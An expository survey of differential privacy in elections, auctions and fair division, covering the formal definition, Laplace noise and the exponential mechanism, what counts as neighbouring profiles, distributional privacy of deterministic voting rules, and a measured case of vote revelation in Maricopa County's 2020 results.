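# Differential Privacy in Voting, Matching and Auctions

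## What an outcome reveals, and how differential privacy limits it

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much the published result of a computation may depend on any one person's data. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2006) set out the standard for statistical databases. Elections, auctions and matching procedures are structured much like those databases, in that many people submit private information and others can see the result. Researchers have since applied the definition to these settings, where the result is a winner, a price or an assignment instead of a statistic.

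*How Private Are Commonly-Used Voting Rules?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a voter called Alice. She casts a ballot, and the officials announce only the winner. An observer who knows nothing about Alice has estimated everybody else's vote from questionnaires or social media, and those votes happen to tie. Alice's ballot must have broken the tie, so the observer now knows how she voted. Ties are fairly common in real data. The paper cites a count of 9.2% among elections that used the single transferable vote (a ranked ballot with elimination in rounds) in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. It is a lot to assume that an observer knows nearly every other ballot in a national election, but in a small group, knowing one's own vote can be enough. A member of a three-person committee who votes no and sees the motion pass knows that both colleagues voted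 yes.

Ballot secrecy does not help here. *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as stopping anyone, including election officials, from linking a voter to the content of a ballot, but nobody looked at Alice's ballot. Cryptographic counting does not help either. Secure function evaluation, also known as secure multi-party computation, lets voters compute a result jointly so that no coalition up to a chosen size learns more than the result, but the result is what gives Alice away. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) treats the decision about what to compute as separate from the decision about how to compute it. A secure implementation cannot fix a function whose result leaks private information.

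Meisingseth and Rechberger (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of work that combines secure computation and differential privacy, call the goals of the two fields "essentially orthogonal". Each protects something the other does not. Secure computation hides whether a landslide was 90 to 10 or 60 to 40, since the winner is the same, while differential privacy by itself limits only the effect of changing one ballot, or a few. The obvious way to get both is to choose a differentially private rule and run it inside a secure protocol. For now it is simplest to assume the central model, in which a trusted body sees every true report and only what it publishes has to be private.

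### The definition

A profile is the full list of reports, one per participant. Reports can be rankings or approvals in an election, bids in an auction, or valuations when dividing goods. Two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one participant's report. A voting rule turns a profile into an outcome, usually a single winner. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. More generally, a mechanism is any procedure that maps reports to an outcome, and it may be randomised. When participants assign numerical values to outcomes, the social welfare of an outcome is the sum of the values they assign to it.

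A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring profiles x and y and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own randomness, not from any assumption about how people tend to vote. The inequality must hold for every pair of profiles that differ in one person's report. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure", and one person's report can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε (ε is epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy.

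Even a small allowance δ (delta) can permit a serious breach of privacy. Suppose a rule picks one of n voters at random and publishes that voter's ballot with the name attached. The rule satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes somebody every time. For this reason, Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call values on the order of 1/n "very dangerous" and want δ to be smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in the number of people.

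No ordinary voting rule meets the definition. Liu and colleagues show this with three voters and two candidates. The ballots a, a, b elect a under plurality, but if the first ballot changes to b, a cannot win. Putting S = {a} into the inequality gives 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 1, which makes the guarantee empty. Dwork and Roth give the general argument. If a deterministic rule can produce two different outcomes, we can start from a profile that yields one and change the ballots one at a time until the profile yields the other. At some step a single ballot changes the result, and an observer who knows that the profile is one of the two on either side of that step can work out that ballot from the outcome. A private rule must therefore either use randomness or produce the same outcome whatever the ballots are.

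### What ε lets an observer infer

Suppose an observer knows every ballot except Alice's and is weighing two possibilities for hers. By Bayes's rule, seeing the outcome multiplies the observer's odds by the probability of that outcome if she voted one way, divided by its probability if she voted the other. Pure differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* uses this bound to show how much an observer's suspicion can change, and the same calculation gives the following limits.

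| ε | Most the odds can be multiplied by | A 50% suspicion ends up between | A 10% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47.5% and 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27% and 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% and 99.3% | 94% |

At ε = 0.1, the observer learns almost nothing. At 1, the outcome can give a real hint about what a participant reported, but nothing close to proof, and at 5 it could in principle all but reveal the report. These are upper limits, and a mechanism may reveal much less on most profiles. Dwork and Roth also point out that a mechanism that fails to meet even a large ε may expose someone completely, or the breach may be meaningless because the revealing outcome is very unlikely or the profiles that produce it are contrived.

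Ted writes that the bounds still hold for an observer who knows less. That is right if the observer regards Alice's ballot as independent of the others, but it can fail otherwise. If the observer is convinced that Alice votes the way her village votes, a result that reveals the village's leaning could greatly change the observer's belief about how Alice votes, even at a small ε. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty with before-and-after readings of ε, which mix what can be learned about a population with what can be learned from one person's record. One way to separate the two is to assume a "strong adversary", who already knows every record but the target's. Another is to assume that the records are independent.

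A different comparison avoids both assumptions. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) compares what an observer concludes when the mechanism uses Alice's data with what the same observer would have concluded if a fixed default value had replaced it. Under differential privacy the two are close, whatever the observer already knew. The observer can still learn something about Alice from the village result, but would have learned nearly the same thing if her ballot had been blank. This seems the right way to understand the guarantee in an election, where results are published to inform people about the electorate. It also shows the guarantee's limit, since someone with predictable politics gains little from it.

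The guarantee is weaker for people who act together. Dwork and Roth show that pure ε-differential privacy for one person becomes kε for a group of k. When ε is 0.1, a household of five that always votes alike can therefore change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Privacy losses from separate releases also add up. If officials publish a winner at ε = 0.5 and then a noisy vote total at ε = 0.5, with fresh randomness each time, the two together are private at ε = 1.

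Nothing people later do with the published outcome alone can weaken the privacy guarantee, so it limits the consequences for a participant as well as what others can infer about her. Suppose Alice's employer will punish her with probability 1% after seeing the result if she votes one way. At ε = 1, the probability is at most 2.7% if she votes the other way, provided the employer learns about her ballot only through the result.

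### Noise on a count

The amount of randomness a mechanism needs depends on how much one person can change the quantity it computes. Dwork and colleagues named the largest change between any two neighbouring profiles the sensitivity of the quantity. The number of votes for a given candidate has sensitivity 1, regardless of the size of the electorate.

One way to publish such a number privately is to add noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical, sharply peaked curve whose density at distance y from zero is proportional to e^(−y/b). The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. This noise gives ε-differential privacy because changing one report moves the true number, and with it the whole curve, by at most the sensitivity, and a shift of that size changes the height of the curve at any point by a factor of at most e^ε.

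For a vote count at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 votes and exceeds three votes in either direction about 5% of the time. At ε = 0.1 the corresponding figures are 14 votes and 30 votes. None of this grows with the electorate, so the noise that swamps a committee vote is invisible in a city. (That depends on trusting the body that counts. If voters must each scramble their own ballot first, as in the survey technique called randomized response, the error is much larger.)

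Publishing a whole tally takes more noise. A voter who switches from one candidate to another changes two plurality counts by one each, so the total change is 2 and each count needs noise of scale 2/ε. Under approval voting, where voters may support any number of candidates, one ballot can change every count. The lecture notes *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max* (Smith, 2023) give the example of a vote on the name of a course mascot, with 100 proposed names and ε = 0.5. Releasing all the scores would mean perturbing each by about 200 votes, which is a lot of noise if people only want to know which name won.

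### Choosing one outcome: the exponential mechanism

Sometimes adding noise to the answer makes no sense. Smith's other example is a seller setting a single price for a song when every buyer would pay up to 70 cents. A price of 69 cents earns nearly as much as the best price, but a price of 71 cents sells nothing. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar proposed a mechanism for such problems and also considered how it would affect bidders' incentives to be honest. The mechanism scores every possible outcome, then picks one at random, strongly favoring those with high scores.

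Ted's *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* derives the mechanism from a poll on the best science-fiction book of the year. Suppose e^ε is 2 and the only change to hide is one person joining or leaving the poll. The leading book has 50 votes and the runner-up has 49. One new voter could tie them, and tied books need equal chances of being chosen, so the runner-up must already have at least half the leader's chance. Each missing vote halves the probability, so a book three votes behind needs at least an eighth of the leader's chance, and no book's chance reaches zero.

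The general form, which Dwork and Roth state for any set of outcomes and any score, chooses each outcome with probability proportional to

e^(ε × score / (2 × sensitivity)),

where the sensitivity is the most that one report can change the score of any single outcome. This last point is where the saving comes from. In the mascot vote one ballot can alter all 100 scores, but it alters each by no more than one, so the sensitivity is 1.

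The proof of privacy also shows why the expression above contains a 2. That expression gives each outcome's weight, and an outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Changing one report moves each score by at most the sensitivity, so each weight, and therefore the sum, changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). In the worst case, an outcome's weight rises while the sum falls, and the two factors multiply to e^ε. The 2 was unnecessary in Ted's poll because a new voter never lowers a score, so the sum could not fall as a weight rose. It is needed when a voter can move a vote from one candidate to another.

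The accuracy bound follows from the same weights. An outcome whose score falls short of the best by g or more has at most e^(−εg / (2 × sensitivity)) times the weight of the best. There are fewer such outcomes than there are outcomes altogether, so the chance of choosing any of them is less than the number of outcomes times that fraction. Set this equal to a tolerable probability of failure and solve for g:

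g = (2 × sensitivity / ε) × ln(number of outcomes / failure probability).

The chosen outcome scores within g of the best, except with the stated failure probability. g depends on the number of outcomes only through its logarithm. For the mascot, with a 1% chance of failure, g is 4 × ln(10,000), or about 36.8 votes. By comparison, publishing the whole list adds roughly 200 votes of noise to every score. A name that leads all the others by 37 votes wins at least 99% of the time.

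### A worked election

Suppose 100 voters choose among three candidates, A, B and C, who get 50, 47 and 3 votes, and let ε be 1. The score is the vote count, so the sensitivity is 1 and the weights are e^25, e^23.5 and e^1.5. B's weight is e^−1.5, or about 0.223, times A's, and C's is negligible. A therefore wins with probability 1/1.223, or about 0.82. Now suppose one voter switches from B to A.

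| Candidate | Votes | Chance of winning | Votes after the switch | Chance after the switch | Larger chance ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.818 | 51 | 0.924 | 1.13 |
| B | 47 | 0.182 | 46 | 0.076 | 2.40 |
| C | 3 | 5.1 × 10^−11 | 3 | 3.5 × 10^−11 | 1.46 |

Every ratio is below e^1 ≈ 2.72, as the definition requires. C's chance falls even though C's votes have not changed, because the sum of the weights has grown.

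For a 5% chance of failure, the general bound requires a lead of 2 × ln(60), about 8.2 votes, although a lead of six is enough with only two serious candidates. Both requirements are numbers of votes, not percentages. If all three totals were multiplied by 100, A would lead by 300, and the chance of announcing the wrong winner would drop below 1 in 10^65.

Now suppose Alice is the voter who might have switched, and an observer who knows the other 99 ballots thinks she is equally likely to have chosen A or B. If A wins, the observer's probability that she voted for A rises from 50% to 53%. If B wins, the probability that she voted for B rises to 71%, close to the 73% ceiling. Ordinary plurality would have revealed nothing, because A wins whichever way she votes. The random rule therefore leaks a little on profiles where plurality leaks nothing, but it also limits the leak on profiles where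 plurality would reveal a vote completely.

Alice's original case is one of those. Suppose the other ballots split 50 for A and 50 for B, so that hers decides. Her candidate then leads by 51 to 50 and, under the exponential mechanism at ε = 1, wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. An observer who started at even odds on how Alice voted ends at 62%, whereas plurality would have made the observer certain. In exchange, the candidate with more votes loses 38% of the time.

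## Which changes to the input must be hidden

In the worked election, ε measured how well a voter's choice was hidden, assuming the voter was known to have taken part. The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify which profiles count as neighbours, so the same ε can protect quite different things. Dwork and Roth illustrate this with a social network. If neighbouring networks differ by one friendship, an observer learns little about whether two particular people are friends. If they differ by one person, who may have up to n friendships, an observer learns little about whether that person belongs to the network. Hiding a person is much harder than hiding a friendship, and may not be necessary.

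### Switching a vote or staying at home

In papers on private voting, the change to be hidden is usually the replacement of one ballot, with the number of voters fixed. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) both use this definition. It suits an election with public turnout. The guarantee covers only what was on the ballots, so officials may announce exactly how many people voted, and even who they were.

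Another definition calls two profiles neighbours if one contains an extra participant. The outcome must then reveal little about whether Alice voted at all. Exact turnout becomes sensitive too, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) points out for data sets in general. This definition matters when taking part is itself revealing, as in a ballot of a patients' group or an auction where a bid shows that a company is interested.

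A guarantee for adding and deleting also limits the effect of a switched vote, but less tightly. Let x be the profile with Alice's ballot, z the same profile without it, and y the profile with a different ballot in its place. Applying the guarantee once for the deletion and once for the addition gives

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(z) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

So a guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or deleting one person becomes (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacing one, as *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) states. Ted's poll on science-fiction books, which hid one person joining or leaving with e^ε equal to 2, comes very close to this limit. Suppose there are only two books and one trails by ten votes, so it wins with probability 1/1,025. If one of its supporters leaves the poll, it trails by eleven and its chance drops to 1/2,049,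 about half of what it was. If the supporter switches to the leading book instead, it trails by twelve and its chance drops to 1/4,097, about a quarter of the original.

Hiding the replacement of a vote sometimes takes no more noise than hiding its addition or removal. The number of votes for a single candidate changes by at most one whether a supporter stays at home or votes for someone else, so the same Laplace noise gives ε-differential privacy under both definitions. *Beyond Membership* (2025) therefore recommends working out a particular algorithm's replacement guarantee directly where possible.

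*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private machine learning, calls a replacement guarantee roughly "twice as strong" at the same ε and warns against comparing values of ε across definitions. The "twice as strong" comparison is a fair rule of thumb for hiding what a report contains, but not for hiding whether someone participated. A voting rule that publishes the exact turnout alongside a privately chosen winner can satisfy the replacement definition, yet anyone who knows how many other people voted learns whether Alice did.

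If the electoral roll is public and fixed, we can treat abstention as one of the possible reports. Changing a ballot to an abstention is then an ordinary replacement, so the guarantee hides both whether Alice voted and how. However, officials can no longer publish the exact turnout.

### Groups, and why the rule has to be random

The argument that turned ε into 2ε works for any number of single changes, so a guarantee of ε for one person becomes kε for a group of k. At ε = 1, an observer who initially thinks "all five members of the household chose A" and "all five chose B" are equally likely could become 99.3% sure of one of them. Dwork and Roth regard it as desirable that the guarantee weakens for larger groups, since replacing the whole population ought to change the results.

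Voters who pool their knowledge do not weaken Alice's privacy guarantee, because it already allows for an observer who knows every other ballot. But their own ballots, taken together, have weaker protection and more influence than a single ballot. At ε = 0.1, twenty voters acting together can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^2, or about 7.4, so they could raise a candidate's chance of winning from 1% to at most 7.4%.

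The allowance δ grows faster than ε, because each added person multiplies the earlier total by e^ε and adds another δ. For k people the total is δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). At ε = 0.1, the total is about 6.2δ for five people and 1,400δ for fifty, so an allowance of one in a million for one person becomes about one in 700 for a group of fifty.

Any profile of n voters can be turned into any other by changing at most n ballots, one at a time. Under pure differential privacy, an outcome with probability p in one profile therefore has probability at least p × e^(−nε) in every other. An outcome that is possible in one profile must then be possible in all of them, so a deterministic rule satisfies pure differential privacy only if it gives the same outcome for every profile.

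Li and colleagues use the same chain to compare candidates under a neutral rule, one that treats all candidates alike. If we swap two candidates' names on every ballot, a neutral rule swaps their chances of winning. The swap changes at most n ballots, so no candidate's chance can be more than e^(nε) times another's, even if every voter prefers the same one. If a committee of three unanimously prefers one of two options and ε is 1, the other option must still win with probability at least 1/(1 + e^3), or 4.7%. With 100 voters, the minimum is about 4 × 10^−44. This forced error matters for a committee but is negligible in a city election, where the errors that matter in practice come from close results.

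As the three-ballot plurality example showed, allowing a δ below 1 does not make a deterministic rule private, because a single ballot can change an outcome's probability from 1 to 0. A randomised rule can spread that change over many ballots. Random dictatorship picks one of the n voters at random and elects her favourite. It always elects a unanimous favourite, yet changing one ballot shifts its probabilities by at most 1/n, and Sakaue and colleagues show that it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. At ε = 0, no rule that respects unanimity can have a smaller δ. Switching all n ballots from A to B one at a time must lower A's probability from 1 to 0, so at least one switch must lower it by 1/n or more. Random dictatorship can still reveal a vote. If Alice is the only voter who puts C first, C wins with probability 1/n, and that result reveals her first choice to anyone who knows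 the other ballots.

### One value or a whole valuation: fair division

A person's report usually has several parts, and a mechanism may hide one part without hiding the whole. *Differentially Private Fair Division* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) studies how much it matters which of these is hidden. In its setting, n people, called agents, divide m indivisible items, such as time slots at a shared facility. The agents report how much they value the items, and the mechanism publishes who gets what. The reports can be sensitive because they may show when someone is free or, if the items are employees being divided among teams, what a manager thinks of them.

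An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's share to her own. This can be impossible, as with two siblings and one toy, so the usual aim is envy-freeness up to c items (EFc). If one agent envies another, removing some set of at most c items from the envied share must end the envy. Without privacy, c = 1 is always achievable. Ignoring the reports and giving each of the n agents an equal number of the m items is perfectly private and achieves a c of about m/n, because removing an agent's entire share ends any envy of it. A useful private mechanism must therefore achieve a smaller c.

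Suppose neighbouring profiles differ in one agent's value for one item. Adding noise to the value of each share does not work, because the items may be worth so little to an agent that the noise swamps them. Manurangsi and Suksompong count items instead. They arrange the items in a line and consider only allocations that give each agent an unbroken stretch. The score of an allocation depends on roughly how many items we would have to disregard before it looked fair to everyone. Changing one value moves this score by at most 1, since we can always disregard the altered item. There are at most (mn)^n such allocations, and at least one of them has a nearly perfect score. The exponential mechanism therefore finds an allocation with c of order

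1 + (n × ln(mn) + ln(1/β)) / ε,

where β is the probability of failure. For a fixed number of agents, c grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Proportionality is a less demanding standard, under which each agent should get at least 1/n of her value for everything, again up to c items. For this the dependence on n also becomes logarithmic.

If an agent's whole valuation may change, all m of its values may differ, so group privacy turns the per-item guarantee of ε into a guarantee of mε for the whole agent. No other method can do much better. For a fixed number of agents, Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that c must grow at least as fast as √m under both standards for any mechanism that succeeds with high enough probability.

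The proof for proportionality starts from a profile in which every agent values every item at zero. Some agent receives at most m/n items with probability at least 1/n. Suppose her new valuation is chosen by flipping a coin for each item, making it worth either 1 or 0. The original allocation doesn't depend on these coins, so her share will often contain too few valuable items, with a shortfall of order √(m/n). At least one valuation must therefore leave her short with probability 1/(8n) or more. Replacing her zeros with that valuation is a single neighbouring change, so when she reports it truthfully, the mechanism still leaves her short with probability at least e^(−ε)/(8n).

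For envy-freeness, the lower bound is of order √((m/n) × log n) when the number of items m is much larger than the number of agents n. Dupré la Tour (2026), in *Differentially Private Multicolor Discrepancy and Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, showed that a mechanism can match this rate without reading the valuations, so its ε is zero. The mechanism gives each item to a random agent, or uses a fixed equal division when that gives a better guarantee. If the whole valuation must stay private, using the agents' valuations can therefore improve the worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor.

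The explicit constants in the two papers give the following guarantees for three agents with a 5% chance of failure.

| Items | c when one value may change (ε = 1) | c when a whole valuation may change (reports ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 174 | 334 |
| 10,000 | 210 | 1,188 |
| 1,000,000 | 294 | 11,848 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual allocations may be much fairer. The lower bound is also far below the values in the right-hand column. Its constant is 0.01, so with a million items and ε = 1 it rules out only c ≤ 6, and only for mechanisms that succeed more than 99.8% of the time. The results establish that the growth rates differ, but not how large the gap is at practical scales.

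When only one value may change, Dupré la Tour reduced c from order n log m to order √n + log³ m at a fixed ε, assuming a share is worth the sum of its items' values. The algorithm may take exponential time. If all values come from a fixed public list, such as a ten-point scale, there is a fast algorithm whose c grows only with powers of the logarithms of the number of items and the length of the list.

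The same paper shows that c cannot stay constant as the numbers of agents and items grow, a question Manurangsi and Suksompong had left open. With enough items, c must be at least of order (log n)/ε. To see why, suppose coin flips decide whether each agent values each item. At ε = 1, privacy means that the published allocation can shift the odds on any one coin by a factor of at most e, so an agent values any given item in her own share with probability at most 73%. The more agents there are, the worse off the unluckiest one is likely to be.

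Protecting single values therefore allows reasonably fair allocations, but it gives weaker protection to patterns across many values. Suppose Alice's religion keeps her from using the facility on any of the 50 Fridays in the schedule. At ε = 0.1 per value, the allocation reveals little about whether she is free on one particular Friday. But her pattern involves 50 values, so an observer's odds that she avoids Fridays altogether could rise by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148.

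### What officials publish

A privacy guarantee covers a specific output, and anything else officials release needs its own guarantee. If they publish a noisy tally and use it to determine the winner, announcing the winner adds no privacy loss, because the winner depends on the ballots only through the tally. But choosing a winner with a differentially private method does not make it safe to publish the exact counts.

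The impossibility above also applies to publishing the lottery itself, meaning each candidate's probability of winning, which officials might want to do so that people can check that the draw was fair. These probabilities are a deterministic function of the ballots. In the worked election, A's chance was 0.818 and B's was 0.182. The ratio is e^1.5, so at ε = 1 anyone who saw the probabilities could calculate that A led by exactly three votes. The observer who knew the other 99 ballots could then work out Alice's. Sakaue and colleagues therefore state their privacy results for the one winner drawn, not for the full lottery. Each further draw, say after a complaint, adds another ε to the total privacy loss, and enough draws would reveal the lottery approximately.

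In the local model, voters randomise their own ballots before sending them, so the messages need protection too. For protocols with several rounds, Hillebrand and colleagues apply the definition to the whole transcript, which records the voters queried, how they were asked to randomise, their replies and any public random choices. Protecting the transcript also protects the winner, but a protocol could keep the winner private while its messages expose every voter.

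In fair division, the guarantees above cover the complete published allocation. If participants learn only their own shares, a weaker standard called joint differential privacy may be enough. The time a computation takes can also depend on the reports. Dupré la Tour's general algorithm repeats random trials until one succeeds, and the chance of success depends on the valuations. The paper's guarantee explicitly excludes running time, so someone who times the algorithm might learn something that ε does not measure.

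## How private an ordinary election already is

When Alice's vote broke a tie, the candidate with more votes still lost 38% of the time under the exponential mechanism. People expect a public election to have one correct result that a recount will confirm, so such a rule is probably unacceptable. Liu and colleagues note that most, if not all, high-stakes political elections use deterministic rules, partly because it is hard to verify that officials ran a random procedure correctly.

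Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, raise the more basic objection that a single ballot should decide a one-vote race, which differential privacy rules out. They also object that the definition compares several versions of a data set, while an election happens only once. This second objection seems less serious, because the definition only concerns what a mechanism would do if the profile were different. But they are right about close races. In a large electorate, noise changes only very close results, which are the ones people recount.

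Randomness does little harm in some votes, such as when the second most popular mascot occasionally wins a poll or an online service sometimes promotes its users' second choice. *B-Privacy* (2025) reports that when some people's votes carry more weight than others', adding noise to the published tally can make the vote much more private while keeping it largely transparent. Randomness is harder to accept in committees. Their members might agree to a lottery, but at ε = 1 a six-to-three majority would lose 18% of the time.

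For public elections, we can instead ask how much privacy a deterministic rule already provides. That depends on what the observer doesn't know.

### Ignorance in place of noise

Differential privacy assumes that the observer may know every ballot but one. Distributional differential privacy (DDP), which Bassily, Groce, Katz and Smith introduced in 2013, assumes that the observer is unsure how the others voted. This uncertainty hides a person's ballot, as added noise does in a differentially private mechanism.

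Liu and colleagues use a simple version. Let Δ be a set of probability distributions over ballots, each describing what an observer might believe about a typical voter. A rule M is (ε, δ, Δ)-DDP if, for every distribution in Δ, every voter i, every two ballots x and x′ and every set S of outcomes,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | voter i casts x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ S | voter i casts x′] + δ,

where X is a random profile whose ballots are drawn independently from that distribution. The inequality looks much like the one for ordinary differential privacy, but M can now be deterministic, since the probabilities come from X.

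Suppose an observer thinks that each of 10,000 voters chooses A with probability 70%, independently of the others, and officials publish the exact count. The observer's probability that Alice, one of the voters, chose A then becomes A's share of the vote. About 95% of the time that share is between 69.1% and 70.9%, so the observer learns almost nothing about her.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for the histogram, the number of times each possible ballot was cast. Let p be the lowest probability that any distribution in Δ gives to any ballot. For every ε of at least 2 ln(1 + 1/(pn)), the histogram satisfies DDP with a δ that shrinks exponentially in pn × ε², where any ε above 2 ln 2 is treated as 2 ln 2. Most of the common voting rules determine the winner from the histogram alone, so announcing the winner is at least as private as publishing the histogram.

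The quantity pn is the expected number of copies of the rarest ballot, and the theorem is useful only when this number is large, as it is for a two-candidate race in a city. With ten candidates, however, there are 3,628,800 possible rankings. Even if all were equally likely, a million voters would cast each one about 0.28 times on average. The theorem would then apply only when ε is above 3, and even then would give no useful bound on δ.

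### Comparing voting rules

A rule that satisfies DDP with some ε and δ also satisfies it with any larger values, so one rule can have a weaker guarantee than another just because its proof was looser. To compare rules fairly, Liu and colleagues define exact DDP, in which neither parameter can be lowered without raising the other. They then set ε to zero, which makes δ the most that changing one ballot can alter the probability of any set of outcomes.

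Suppose five voters choose between a and b by majority, so a wins with five, four or three votes. Let δ be the probability that a wins if Alice votes a, minus the probability that a wins if she votes b. Each probability is a sum over the three winning totals. The term for five votes when Alice votes a equals the term for four votes when she votes b, because both require the other four voters to choose a. These terms cancel, as do the terms for four votes when she votes a and three when she votes b. This leaves only the probability that the others split two against two. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, δ is 6/16, or 0.375.

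So δ is the probability that Alice's vote decides the result. With 10,000 other voters, δ is 0.8% if each supports a with probability 50%, about 1 in 380,000 if the probability is 52%, and about 10^−24 if it is 55%. Liu and colleagues prove that with two candidates, if a needs a fraction α of the votes, δ is of order 1/√n when Δ contains a distribution in which a's expected support is exactly α, and exponentially small in n otherwise. A motion that needs two-thirds of the votes is therefore least private when the observer expects two-thirds support.

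At ε = 0, even a slight change in a probability counts towards δ, so a δ of order 1/√n is less alarming than Dwork and Roth's warning about 1/n suggests. In the evenly divided electorate, a wins with probability 50.4% if Alice votes for a and 49.6% if she doesn't. Raising ε to 0.016 covers that difference and reduces δ to zero.

For three or more candidates, the theorem covers a large family of voting rules, including plurality, approval of a fixed number of candidates, Borda (more points for each higher place in a ranking) and maximin (which judges candidates by their worst head-to-head result). δ is of order 1/√n if Δ includes the distribution that makes all rankings equally likely. A distribution is "unstable" if an arbitrarily small shift in support could change the winner, and δ is exponentially small if Δ contains no unstable distribution. The theorem does not cover the single transferable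 vote, because moving a candidate up a ballot can make that candidate lose, but computations suggest that it behaves similarly.

Liu and colleagues also calculated exact values of δ for three candidates and up to 50 voters, with all rankings equally likely. Their fitted curves put δ at 50 voters at about 0.121 for Borda, 0.116 for the single transferable vote, 0.110 for maximin, 0.108 for plurality and 0.106 when voters approve two candidates. The differences between these rules are small, and δ depends far more on how evenly the observer expects the electorate to divide.

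### Where the assumptions fail

These results assume that the observer knows no individual ballots, regards votes as independent and considers every ballot possible. The inequality has to hold for each distribution in Δ separately, so DDP does not measure what the observer learns about which distribution is right. For example, a voting rule can satisfy DDP even if the result shows that Alice's village leans heavily towards A.

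Small precincts get much less protection. With ten voters who each support A with probability 70%, A's share of the vote often falls anywhere between 40% and 100%, and the observer's belief about how Alice voted changes with it. There is a 2.8% chance that all ten agree, in which case the count reveals every vote.

A precinct can be unanimous without being tiny. If 50 voters each support A with probability 99%, there is a 61% chance that they all choose A. Since pn is only 0.5, the histogram theorem guarantees no useful privacy. If the vote is unanimous, an observer who was already 99% sure of Alice's vote learns little from the count but can now prove how she voted, which might matter to an employer or a vote buyer.

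The guarantee also disappears if the observer knows nearly all the ballots. Someone who knows 9,990 out of 10,000 can subtract them from the published count to get the count for the remaining ten. If they know every ballot but Alice's, the count reveals her vote, while announcing just the winner reveals it only if her vote was decisive. Cryptographers usually accept such leaks. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, defines ballot secrecy with an exception for votes that people can deduce from the outcome and what they already know.

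In *Smoothed Differential Privacy*, Liu, Wang and Xia (2021) let the observer know all the other ballots but treat the election as random. For each profile x, they find the smallest δ that satisfies the ordinary differential privacy inequality between x and its neighbours. They average this δ over random profiles, in which each voter's ballot is drawn independently from some distribution in a given set, and then take the largest average over all choices of distributions. Ordinary differential privacy implies this smoothed version, which implies DDP.

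For a deterministic rule, δ is 1 on any profile where changing one ballot would change the outcome, and 0 on the rest. The smoothed δ is therefore the probability that one ballot could change the outcome. With 10,001 voters, each equally likely to vote either way, it is about 1.6%. Raising ε doesn't reduce it, because an observer who knows every other ballot would learn a decisive vote from the outcome. For an exact histogram of the votes, δ is 1 on every profile, since changing any ballot changes the histogram.

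Liu, Wang and Xia show that histograms can be differentially private if some ballots go missing at random. They cite an estimate that the US postal service may have lost up to 300,000 ballots in 2020, or 0.2% of all votes. If A and B had equal votes, the number of A's ballots lost would vary with a standard deviation of about 270, which would hide one voter well. They simulate the same rate of loss for presidential elections since 1920 and find a δ between 10^−32 and 10^−8. Their theorem is weaker, because at this rate of loss it applies only when ε is at least 6.9. The simulations also found a very small δ at ε = 0.5.

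This is a fragile basis for privacy because officials try not to lose ballots, the losses may not be random, and a precinct with 20 voters will usually lose none. The guarantee is also an average over elections, so a voter cannot conclude from it that her own precinct was protected.

### What published results reveal in practice

In most American states anyone can look up who voted, and often where and by what method. If published results show that everyone in a group made the same choice, anyone can match that choice to their names. Kuriwaki and colleagues call this vote revelation and measured it in the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in roughly 60 contests. They used cast vote records, which list the choices on each anonymous ballot, to reconstruct the results at several levels of detail. They counted a voter as exposed if even one of her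 choices could be deduced.

| Results published by | Voters exposed to everyone | Share of voters | Further voters exposed to someone who knows only her own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct | 19 | 0.0009% | 56 |
| Precinct and voting method | 1,088 | 0.05% | 1,225 |
| Individual ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% | 2,798 |

The county already publishes results by precinct and voting method. Releasing every ballot would expose another 2,404 people, or about 0.12% of voters, because each record also shows the ballot style (the set of contests a voter was eligible for), which divides some precincts into smaller groups. Seeing the choices on one ballot together adds nothing to this count. If ten people in a group all chose Trump and six of them supported a tax, their individual ballots still don't show which six.

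Of the exposed voters, 86% had cast either ballots for federal offices only or provisional ballots, which officials accept while they check a voter's eligibility. These two kinds made up 0.6% of all ballots. Without them, 496 people would have been exposed. The figures assume a complete list of who voted and by what method. Maricopa's public voter file doesn't distinguish provisional from in-person voting, so some of this exposure is only potential.

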